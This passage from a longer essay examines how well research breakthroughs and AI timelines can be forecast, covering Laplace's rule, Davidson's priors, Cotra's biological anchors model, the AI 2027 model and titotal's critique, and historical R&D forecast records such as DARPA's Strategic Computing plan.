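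But this argument concerns the content of a discovery, not its date. Russell and Norvig predicted when a computer would win at chess without knowing how the winning program would work. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance claims even less, since they don't claim to know whether it will happen. Popper himself accepted that economists can predict certain developments under certain conditions. McDonough thinks such forecasts may deserve some confidence for the next few years, but not for ten years ahead.

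Popper's argument is a bigger problem for forecasts about methods. A forecaster can list the rival methods she has heard of, but not the ones nobody has thought of yet. If new methods often win, her probabilities for the known ones should add up to less than 100%, and she has to decide how much to leave for unknown ones.

### Probabilities for ideas nobody has had

Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how she could put a number on the remainder. His decision maker can't name future ideas, but she can ask whether the next one will be new or will repeat something already tried. One rule he analyses, for a funder who has backed *T* projects of which *k* brought a new idea, is

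chance that the next project brings a new idea = (α × *k* + θ) / (*T* + θ)

Here θ reflects how strongly she expected new ideas at the start, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much the new ideas she has already found make her expect more. Suppose 12 of her 40 projects brought a new idea. If θ is 1 and α is 0.5, the chance that her next project brings one is 7/41, or about 17%. If α is 0, the chance is 1/41, or about 2%.

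With this rule, a forecaster can give a probability to ideas nobody has conceived, despite Popper's argument. But the same record can give her 17% or 2%, depending on a number she has to supply. Schipper treats α and θ as descriptions of a person's beliefs, which an observer could work out from the bets the person accepts. The rule also assumes that each project comes about in much the same way as the last, so the order of past successes doesn't matter. That assumption is doubtful in a field that has recently changed its methods or grown tenfold.

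### Right about the outcome, wrong about the date

The writer gwern makes a more practical argument in *Timing Technology*, that people can foresee a technology correctly and still get its timing wrong. Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab described researchers who expected fast networks and pocket-sized computers. Reading it three decades later, gwern found their expectations remarkably accurate. Yet few of the people in the book made fortunes from these ideas, because they tended to pursue them a few years too early or too late.

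The timing of a breakthrough is hard to estimate partly because the obstacle often lies outside the field. Virtual reality needed cheap displays, sensors and batteries, and no virtual reality project could bring those prices down by itself. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, recalls that companies spent huge sums on consumer versions and never quite succeeded. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, but nobody could build a practical one until fast electronic switches became available most of a century later.

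Researchers also have little reason to announce that the time is not ripe. Palmer Luckey of Oculus observed that virtual reality researchers don't want to publish a paper concluding that the technology is useless for now and that they should have no job for 20 years. Similarly, in a 1969 poll on AI, 35 of 42 researchers expected machines to approximate adult human intellectual performance in 10 to 100 years. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the poll in 1970 and added that most of the field did not see hardware as the chief obstacle. Gwern estimates that the computers of the time were too weak by a factor of at least a million.

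The claim that outcomes are foreseeable is the weakest part of this argument. gwern gives no count of the Media Lab's hits and misses, and a laboratory that people still read about is likely to have had more hits than most. If incentives generally led researchers to exaggerate how soon things would work, the 2016 and 2022 surveys should have produced dates that were too early, but for most of the milestones reached by 2023 the dates were too late. Incentives are a better reason to distrust grant proposals than surveys, because an applicant who writes that it is too early for an idea to work will probably lose the grant, while a survey respondent loses nothing by being pessimistic.

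Most of gwern's cases are companies and products, such as smartphones, search engines and social networks. Of the 272 American car companies in 1909, three ended up leading the industry. A company that is three years early may go bankrupt and leave the market to a rival, but researchers who are three years early still have a paper that others can build on. The date of a product's success also depends on shoppers, prices and competitors, so predictions of it may be further off than predictions of benchmark results. The argument about outside obstacles applies well to machine learning, since neural network researchers had to wait for chips that other people were developing for video games.

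### Spreading effort and returning to failures

If nobody can pick the right moment, gwern suggests trying many things all the time, putting more effort into whatever looks best and never abandoning the rest entirely. He bases this on Thompson sampling, a statistical method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It selects each option with a probability equal to the current estimated chance that the option is the best.

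A funder might think direction A has a 60% chance of being the best, B 30% and C 10%. If she assigns ten grants at random with those odds, A will get about six, B three and C one. When A's projects fail, she lowers its probability and gives it fewer grants, but its chance never reaches zero. Because a new chip or dataset can turn a bad option into a good one, gwern favours a version of this method that keeps testing weak options at a low, steady rate. The neuroscientist Edward Boyden calls his own version "failure rebooting", returning to a failed idea when progress elsewhere may have made it workable. He credits it for optogenetics, a way of controlling brain cells with light.

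There is also a theoretical reason to go back to earlier approaches. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Nicholas Wu, 2026) models someone who pays to develop new approaches and divides her effort among them. Each approach is either sound or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. When an approach fails, she can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

Suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a sound approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% if it is hard. After one failed year on approach A, the chance that A is sound falls from 50% to 33%. The researcher then spends a year on approach B, which also fails. The problem is now probably hard (69%), and on a hard problem one failed year is only weak evidence that an approach is unsound, so B's failure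 raises the chance that A is sound to 36%. A fresh approach is still more likely than A to succeed in the coming year (19% against 10%), but the gap is smaller than it was before B failed, and fresh approaches take work to devise.

In Nicholas Wu's model, a researcher who doesn't know how hard a problem is does best by alternating between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If she knew how hard it was, she would never go back. An entrepreneur in the model who has to share the rewards with an investor persists too long with old approaches, trying fewer new ones than would be best for the two of them together.

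Thompson sampling still requires forecasts, since the funder has to estimate her 60%, 30% and 10%. She also learns slowly if every grant takes five years to produce a result. But she needs only a rough comparison of the directions and doesn't have to predict when any of them will produce a breakthrough.

### A wide range even when the rate is known

The simplest mathematical model of a date uses a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a direction succeeds, given that it has not yet done so. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance that the direction has still not succeeded after *t* years is

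*e*^(−λ*t*)

If a breakthrough arrives at a constant rate of λ per year, there is a 10% chance of success within 0.105/λ years and a 90% chance within 2.303/λ years. The second period is about 22 times as long as the first for any rate, because λ cancels in the ratio.

If a breakthrough has a 5% chance of happening each year, the average wait is 20 years and the 80% range runs from about 2 years to 46. This range already assumes that the forecaster knows the rate exactly, so as long as the model holds, even reading every paper in the field would not narrow it.

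Waiting doesn't narrow her range either. If ten years pass without success, it still runs from 2 to 46 years, counted from the new date.

### When nobody knows the rate

Forecasters hardly ever know the rate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with this kind of ignorance in his rule of succession. Suppose that a direction has the same unknown chance *p* of success each year, and that before the work starts every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Averaging over all those values, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1). Once 20 years have gone by without success, the chance of at least *m* more such years is

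[1/(21 + *m*)] ÷ [1/21] = 21/(21 + *m*)

After 20 years without success, the rule gives even odds of success within 21 more. The 80% range for the remaining wait is about 2 to 189 years. The average wait is infinite because the rule never excludes success rates very close to zero.

Each further year without success moves the median date two years later. One year is added because time has passed, and the other because the lack of success is evidence that the rate is lower than the forecaster thought. A forecaster who applies the rule correctly will therefore keep postponing the date, which critics often accuse researchers of doing.

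*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that Laplace's rule of succession follows from two assumptions: that all success rates are equally plausible at the start, and that the trials are independent with a constant chance of success. Anyone who finds the rule's answer absurd has to reject one of these assumptions. Laplace's example was the sun, which he took to have risen 1,826,213 times. The rule gives a chance of about 1 in 1.8 million that it will fail to rise the next day, which is far too high for anyone who knows why the sun rises.

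A related rule, named after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, uses only something's age to predict how much longer it will last. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects that such predictions ignore obvious time scales. For example, how long a new play runs depends on when the first reviews appear and how long the producer will keep funding it at a loss. Forecasters should also use what they know about the time scales of research directions, such as the length of a grant and the wait for the next generation of chips.

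### Starting from something better than ignorance

The starting assumption in Laplace's rule of succession suits research badly. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence, counting each year as one trial, and found that it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of work and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The ten-year figure is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

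Davidson keeps the updating but chooses a more sensible chance of success for the first trial. In a simple version, a forecaster who starts with a chance of 1/*N* a year lowers it to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. She bases the starting chance on how long comparable efforts took. One of Davidson's comparisons uses 11 major advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years to complete. For general AI, he prefers a starting chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year. If trials are counted from 1956, a starting chance of 1 in 300 gives a 4% probability of general AI by 2036, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule.

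A funder can do the same for a research direction. If she initially gave it a 2% chance of paying off in its first year, then after 20 years without success her median estimate is 69 more years instead of 21, with a range of about 8 to 621. The longer wait comes almost entirely from her initial judgement, since 20 failures only lower the yearly chance from 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Davidson likewise argues that the absence of general AI so far is not strong evidence that it will stay absent for long.

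A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, called the model useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the model can do without the trials. A forecaster can treat the resulting spread of dates as her belief, and what matters is whether the inputs are reasonable. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the estimate can be no better than the initial judgement.

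The model also deliberately leaves out how close researchers seem to be. Davidson's overall estimate for 2036, which combines several versions of the model, was 8%, and plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. Metaculus forecasters, who could take the latest AI systems into account, gave a median date of October 2032, which implies a chance above 50% by 2036. The definitions differ, and nobody yet knows which estimate is better, but those forecasters evidently give much more weight to evidence about today's systems than to the number of years that have passed.

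In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt measures difficulty in resources instead of years. He considers problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, where people don't know even roughly how much work a solution needs. His approximation gives every doubling of the total effort the same chance of success, between a lowest plausible amount *x* and a highest plausible amount *y*:

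chance of success by the time effort reaches *z* = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

If a problem might take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, each doubling of the total work has a 10% chance of producing the solution. Spending 100 researcher-years without success rules out the lower part of the range, so the next 100 have a 15% chance. But the chance that one more researcher-year will solve the problem is lower than it was at the start. It falls roughly in inverse proportion to the work already done, as the yearly chance does under Laplace's rule.

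Cotton-Barratt doesn't recommend using the formula blindly. The formula gives every extra bit of work some chance of success, but people can be nearly certain that spending another $100 on fusion today won't solve fusion today.

### Many steps and many rivals

The cases so far assume that success takes one event. The ranges change a great deal when a payoff needs several successive steps, or when any of several directions could produce it. In the table, each direction has an average wait of 20 years, except in the second row, where nobody knows the rate.

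| Situation | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Last date ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, known rate of 5% a year | 2.1 years | 14 years | 46 years | 22 |
| One step, unknown rate, after 20 years without success (Laplace) | 2.3 years | 21 years | 189 years | 81 |
| Ten steps in a row, each averaging 2 years | 12 years | 19 years | 28 years | 2.3 |
| First success among ten rivals, each with a rate of 5% a year | 0.2 years | 1.4 years | 4.6 years | 22 |

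With ten steps, slow steps and quick steps tend to cancel out, so the total is much easier to predict than any single step. This assumes that the forecaster knows the rate of every step and that the delays are unrelated. If one step averages 11 years and the other nine average a year each, the total still averages 20 years, but the range widens to between 9 and 35. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a research problem may contain nearly all the difficulty, so quick progress on the other parts would do little to help predict the date.

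A shared cause of delay harms the forecast just as much. If the price of compute determines whether all ten steps take about one year each or about four, and the forecaster thinks the two equally likely, her range is 7 to 50 years. She also has to know how many steps are left. When Davidson tried models with several steps, they gave a much lower chance of success in the early decades than the simpler model did. After that, the chances were within a factor of two of each other, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow for the possibility that only one does.

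With ten rival directions, the first success comes after two years on average instead of 20. The range narrows from 44 years to about four, although the ratio between its ends is unchanged. This is a large improvement for a planner who needs the capability and doesn't care which direction produces it, but it doesn't help a funder choose among the directions, because each has the same 10% chance of succeeding first.

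The number of successes across a field is even easier to predict. If 200 unrelated directions each have a 5% chance of paying off next year, the expected number of payoffs is ten, and the actual number will be between 7 and 13 about three times out of four. Cotton-Barratt also extends his model from a single problem to a whole field. If the difficulties of a field's problems are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, each doubling of total effort should solve about the same number of problems, even though nobody can predict which ones.

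Competition and the averaging of many small improvements help keep a benchmark trend steady while the methods behind it change. They help less when one event affects everyone, as the arrival of reasoning models did in 2024.

### Rates that change with effort

These models all unrealistically assume a constant rate, but a direction with 50 people working on it should succeed sooner than the same direction with five. Davidson allowed for this by also counting trials in units other than calendar years. With his central starting chances, the probability of general AI by 2036 was 4% when each calendar year was a trial, 8% when trials followed the growth in researchers' total work, and 15% when they followed the growth in compute. The last two estimates were higher because work and compute were growing so quickly that the years to 2036 would contain an outsized share of the trials.

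The effect on a single direction can be larger. Suppose five people have worked on it for 20 years, a total of 100 researcher-years, and a forecaster gives even odds that another 100 will produce the breakthrough. Five people would need 20 more years to do that much work, while 50 people would need two. The real speed-up would be smaller because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

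Discoveries can also speed up later discoveries. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which each new idea shortens the expected wait for the next, until the pace of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date. As that date approaches, the error in predicting it doesn't shrink as a fraction of the time remaining, even for a forecaster who knows every number in the model.

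If, for instance, each idea halves the expected wait for the next one, the expected time to the breakthrough is twice the expected wait for the next idea, with a standard deviation of 58% of that time. When the next idea is a year away on average, the forecast is 24 months, give or take 14. When it is a month away, the forecast is two months, give or take five weeks. The error shrinks as the breakthrough gets closer but remains the same share of the forecast, so anyone who needs a year to prepare has to start while the date is still uncertain by about a year.

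Forecasts can change how much effort people make. McDonough gives the example of Marx, whose published prediction of revolution gave capitalists a reason to change their ways and prevent it. In research, a forecast can just as easily make itself come true. Suppose a direction needs 100 researcher-years and five people are working on it. If a respected forecaster predicts that it will take 20 years, nobody new joins and it takes 20 years. If she predicts five years, 15 more people join and it takes five. Either forecast would have a signed timing error of zero, so we could not tell from the score whether she knew anything about the problem.

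A forecast can change the date of a breakthrough by influencing researchers. A forecaster who can estimate how people will respond can include the response in her forecast, so this influence alone doesn't make dates unpredictable. Most forecasts about machine learning are also too obscure to influence many researchers. The likely exceptions are goals that large laboratories announce and then fund.

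### When one measurable input sets the date

The case for forecasting dates is strongest when a research direction is held back by something measurable. Suppose a method will work once developers can afford 1,000 times as much compute as today. If the compute used for the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, developers will reach that level in 4.3 years.

A forecaster doesn't need to know precisely how much compute a method requires. If it might need anything from 100 to 10,000 times today's compute, the date is between 2.9 and 5.7 years away. A hundredfold uncertainty about the requirement becomes a twofold uncertainty about the date because compute grows exponentially. If compute doubled only every two years, the range would widen to between 13 and 27 years.

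Partial knowledge can also set a minimum or maximum on the work a problem will take. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a known, repetitive part that takes 1,000 units of work, so the total can't be less. Another task may have a slow but certain method that takes 100,000 units, so the total needn't be more, and the only uncertainty is whether somebody will find a quicker way. In machine learning, a developer who knows that a method works but is too expensive has a maximum of this kind, and can use the falling price of compute to estimate when the method will become affordable.

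Forecasts of when a breakthrough will happen depend on choosing the right input to track. In 1970, Michie's colleagues considered hardware and concluded that it was not the main obstacle. A forecaster who accepted their view would have had no reason to use the price of compute to predict when neural networks would succeed. Scaling laws now make it possible to test beforehand whether hardware is limiting a method, but only if the method already works in a small model. They therefore can't predict when a direction that still lacks its main idea will succeed.

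## Are detailed numerical forecasts of research payoffs justified?

When one measurable input holds a method back, a forecaster can work out a date from a single growth rate. Other forecasts combine a dozen or more estimates into a probability for every year. The best-known models of this kind forecast capabilities, such as general AI or automated programmers, rather than research payoffs. But a funder who estimates a cost, a chance of success and a value for every proposal relies on the same kind of arithmetic.

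When a forecast is the product of several estimates, their errors multiply too. Suppose there are six estimates, each too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result is typically off by a factor of about 5.5. If they all go in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 64.

### The biological anchors model

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy asked one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her draft report treats compute as the key bottleneck, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. The report compares the compute needed to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with the compute developers will be able to afford each year.

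Nobody has trained such a system, so Cotra used quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors. Several anchors estimate how much computation it would take to train a network with about as much computing power as the human brain. A far larger one estimates all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it. To project how much compute would be available, she estimated how fast spending would grow, how fast the price of compute would fall, and how fast algorithms would become more efficient. Multiplying these together gives the growth in effective compute. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

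If growth is steady, the wait is

years = log(compute needed / compute available today) / log(yearly growth factor)

An error in the growth rate therefore distorts the forecast more than an error in the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that Cotra's assumptions implied 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute, while later data from Epoch AI gave 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI at 3-fold. The table applies these rates to a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, which is close to the actual gap.

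| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Cotra's, with the later figure for physical compute | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Cotra's, with the later figure for algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both later figures | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Cotra's own date is later than the first row suggests because she expected growth to slow. A tenfold error in the required compute would move the date in the first row by less than two years, while changing the rate of algorithmic progress moves it by nine years.

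Cotra's main source for that rate was a 2020 study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved about every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a task nobody has yet achieved, which might require several separate advances. She also wrote that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on this one. Her adjustment looked sensible but seems to have gone in the wrong direction. Even the corrected figure is uncertain, since published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.

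Astral Codex Ten calls the resulting date about twenty years too late. The event has not happened yet, so that judgment is based on newer forecasts. Later data do show that an important input was wrong. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

Some critics had noticed the weak point much earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist remarked that a complicated-looking model could depend mainly on one or two parameters, such as algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used single values for quantities she was unsure of, which made the range of dates too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

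Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the model in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI would arrive. That is a more modest use, but the limits also depend on the growth rate. If transformative AI arrives around 2030, the early limit will have been one of the model's worst outputs.

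### An objection to the structure

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the method would fail whatever numbers were used, because brains and computer programs use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other does. The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 to predict machines of human ability by about 2010, based on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find new methods that would abruptly change how much computation AI needs, which a forecast can't represent if it assumes a steady rate of algorithmic progress. By analogy, nobody could have bought an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but many people could by 1920.

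So far this part of Yudkowsky's argument has done worse than Cotra's assumption of smooth progress. Astral Codex Ten finds only one important break since 2020, reasoning models in 2024, and considers it too small to be the kind of shift he meant. But Yudkowsky also argued that the date would be earlier than Cotra's, because either deep learning would succeed sooner than she thought or the many people looking for something better would find it before the 2050s. This argument uses none of her numbers and relies only on the first success among several rivals tending to come early. At present it looks like the better guide to the date.

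### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. A supplement by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated the arrival date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

The simpler of its two versions extends METR's time horizons, using the length of task a model completes 80% of the time.

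1. Start with a horizon of 15 minutes, which doubles in the next four and a half months.
2. Choose the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Lifland ten years.
3. Choose the shape of the growth. In some simulations every doubling takes equally long. In others each takes 10% less time than the one before, which makes growth faster than exponential.
4. Speed up the result to allow for AI helping with AI research, and add a few months for the system to become cheap.
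5. Repeat many times with different values drawn from the forecasters' ranges.

The other version, which they preferred, replaces part of the extrapolation with direct guesses about how long a series of remaining obstacles will take.

The third step matters most. If each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the last, and the first takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − (1 − α)^*n*) / α

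The table uses this formula with a first doubling of 4.5 months. It leaves out steps 4 and 5 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Time saved at each doubling (α) | Months to a horizon of 1.5 months | Months to a horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 |
| 5% | 36 | 51 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 |

The two forecasters' thresholds give dates more than two years apart with no saving (α = 0) but two months apart with a saving of 20%, so at the higher value their disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs hardly matters. Yet the original model fixed α at 10% whenever it used this kind of growth, and the supplement did not explain why.

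### What titotal found

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, reviews the code and mainly criticizes the accelerating curve. As *n* grows, the formula above approaches *T*/α, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then wherever it starts. A model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach ten years only about eight months later than one starting at 15 minutes. The forecast therefore barely depends on how good today's systems are, which makes it hard to treat as an extrapolation from them.

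titotal also showed that the data can't settle the shape. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, matched METR's 11 points almost equally well. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Other faults were simpler. Running the model backwards implied that AI tools had sped up research since 2022 by far more than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3% to 30%. The write-up of the preferred version fitted a curve to scores on the RE-Bench benchmark, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A widely shared graph of the "AI 2027 prediction" did not come from the model.

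Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500. Their longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, reports how the forecast changed after they corrected the errors and weaknesses that titotal and another critic had found, and Lifland and Kokotajlo made a few small changes of their own. With Lifland's inputs, the median in the simpler version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

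They kept the accelerating curve. They argue that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an ordinary exponential never reaches. They also think that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. After reconsidering, they would have given this kind of growth more weight than the original 45%. The argument makes it plausible that doublings eventually speed up, but it does not establish when the speed-up begins or how strong it is, and the forecast date depends on both.

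Their broader defence is that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines, and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. titotal wants strong theoretical reasons or a good match with past data before anyone bases a life decision on a model. In the comments on the critique, one reader argued that if people choose the curve and its parameters because they feel right, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, but said that building the model had changed his mind and that Kokotajlo had moved his own date to 2028 in large part because of it. So the model did influence their beliefs, though the beliefs they already held clearly shaped it.

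The result depends heavily on who supplies the estimates. The median was 2032 with estimates from the forecasting company FutureSearch, compared with 2027 or 2028 with those from the two original forecasters.

The AI Futures Project has since built a larger model with 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa describes it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) and notes that one parameter, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. His alternative has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. The rough agreement between the models offers only limited support for their forecasts, because Kwa based his model on the larger one and calls his parameter values educated guesses. He also doubts that anyone can test his model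 on past data, since AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

### Judgements that move the answer

*AI 2027* contained enough dated numbers for its authors to check them against what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 72% to 74.5% by the middle of the year, below the forecast of 85%.

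The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged the predictions within each category, then averaged the categories. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors rejected those figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which they consider less informative about AI's abilities. That choice is reasonable, but reporting 84% would also have been reasonable. In July 2026 the authors revised their overall figure to "more like 75%".

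Scoring one prediction involved a similar choice. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the speed of a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the speed shown in the mistaken graph that the group had circulated. Most readers saw the graph, so both comparisons are fair, yet they lead to opposite conclusions about whether time horizons are on schedule.

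A judgement can move a forecast of the future in the same way. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. He made the change partly because of new measurements. METR had changed its tasks, new models had done well, and he now estimated that the time horizon doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5. But he also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

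Cutting the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings. At four months each, that is a little over six months, or about a third of the total revision, though the exact share depends on how his full model treats later doublings. METR's measurements don't imply that the requirement should be one year rather than three. He may well be right to change it, since people learn things from using a system that benchmarks miss. But someone who saw only the new median could easily assume that the whole 18-month revision was a response to data.

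The group has since looked for more ways to estimate this quantity. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) also uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate how far off an automated coder is. If several independent measures pointed to the same requirement, the estimate would depend less on personal judgement.

### Records from single projects

None of these models has reached its target date, so older forecasts for single projects are the best evidence of how such estimates turn out. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1959), RAND economists Andrew Marshall and William Meckling examined 22 American aircraft and missile programmes. After adjusting for inflation and changes in order size, they found that the latest estimates of production cost averaged about 2.4 times the earliest ones. For missiles, then the newest technology,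 the ratio was about four. Programmes also took longer than planned, and errors tended to be larger for designs that needed bigger technical advances.

That last finding probably carries over to machine learning, where a forecast for a slightly larger model is much more reliable than a forecast for a new kind of model. The direction of the errors may not carry over, because weapons contractors gain by promising low costs and early delivery. Grant applicants have the same incentive, but researchers answering a survey don't.

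The economist Edwin Mansfield and Richard Brandenburg (1966) compared forecasts with results for about 70 projects at a large electrical equipment company's laboratory. Managers had given most of the projects at least an 80% chance of technical success, but fewer than half achieved their technical aims. Many of the others fell short because the company had moved the staff to other work or changed what it wanted, not because of technical problems. Mansfield and colleagues later found that projects at two drug companies cost about twice as much as estimated and took between 1.6 and 3 times as long. The companies' estimates of technical success had some relation to the results, but too little to be of much use in choosing projects.

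Managers at an AI laboratory have the same difficulty. A forecast for an internal project has to include the chance that the company reassigns the team, as OpenAI did with its superalignment group ten months into a four-year programme. Mansfield's percentages apply less well to AI laboratories, because much industrial development in the 1960s aimed at modest improvements to known products.

Open Philanthropy asks its staff to give probabilities for predictions about their grants. *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022) reports on 743 that staff had scored. The predictions were fairly well calibrated overall, but their average Brier score of 0.217 was only about 13% better than answering 50% every time. Staff were better at judging how uncertain to be than at telling which outcomes would happen. The predictions covered things like whether an organisation would hire someone or publish a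 report, and staff usually judged the outcomes themselves. The results show that a funder can collect hundreds of scored forecasts with little effort, but they provide little evidence about forecasting technical breakthroughs.

### The Strategic Computing plan

The closest precedent is an attempt to schedule AI research. In October 1983 DARPA, the US defence research agency, published *Strategic Computing*, a ten-year plan with a budget of about $600 million for the first five years. The plan was to build three military systems: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The planners worked backwards from these systems to the software and computers each would need, and put dated milestones for all of them on a chart.

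Some of the requirements were very exact. The planners estimated that the vehicle would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply 7,000 rules a second. An expert system is a program made of if-then rules that people write by hand, and those of the time had around 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second.

At its first public demonstration in 1985, the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometre at walking pace. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour on a road, but it was still far from meeting the later milestones, which required it to cross open country and find its own way. DARPA ended the vehicle project around the end of the decade. In 2005 several vehicles finished a 132-mile course through the Mojave Desert in a DARPA race, some 15 years after the plan had expected comparable abilities.

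The rule counts were precise, but writing rules by hand was the wrong method. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University trained ALVINN, a small neural network, to steer a van by showing it pictures of roads. It had no hand-written rules for driving. The car that won the desert race also relied heavily on machine learning.

*Strategic Computing* (2002), Roland and Shiman's history of the programme of the same name, concludes that the programme never produced the machine intelligence it had promised, though it did advance some technologies, notably computers that do many calculations at once. A single programme can't establish how often such plans fail. The milestones were also partly meant to persuade Congress to fund the programme, so they may have been more ambitious than what the planners privately expected. Still, the plan shows how a schedule that links many parts can fail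 as a whole, because its dates for computers, software and vehicles all assumed that the other parts would arrive on time and fit together.

### What the numbers add

The best argument for writing numbers down is that other people can find the mistakes, which they can't do with a forecast as vague as "AI will probably be able to program quite soon". The AI 2027 code was public, so titotal could find a bug in it, which the forecasters later calculated had shifted their median by nine months. Critics could point to Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress because she had stated it and admitted how little time she had spent on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, mentions that its author had already set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero in the public code because it seemed suspicious.

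Numerical forecasts also let people track their accuracy, and they can make an unstated assumption explicit. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. If AI will soon do most legal work, the fees may be wasted. A person who refuses to estimate when that will happen and enrols anyway has in effect assumed that it is far away.

But a decision usually depends on whether one probability is above or below a break-even point, and seldom needs a probability for every year. Suppose a three-year grant for better programming tools costs 5, and the tools are worth 10 unless superhuman coders arrive before the end of 2027, in which case they are worth nothing. The grant is worthwhile if the chance of that arrival is below 50%. Correcting the AI 2027 model lowered the chance from 55% to 30%, which would reverse the decision. If the tools were worth 50, the break-even chance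 would be 90%, and the grant would be worthwhile under either estimate. A funder can work out the break-even point first and then decide whether a detailed forecast is worth the effort.

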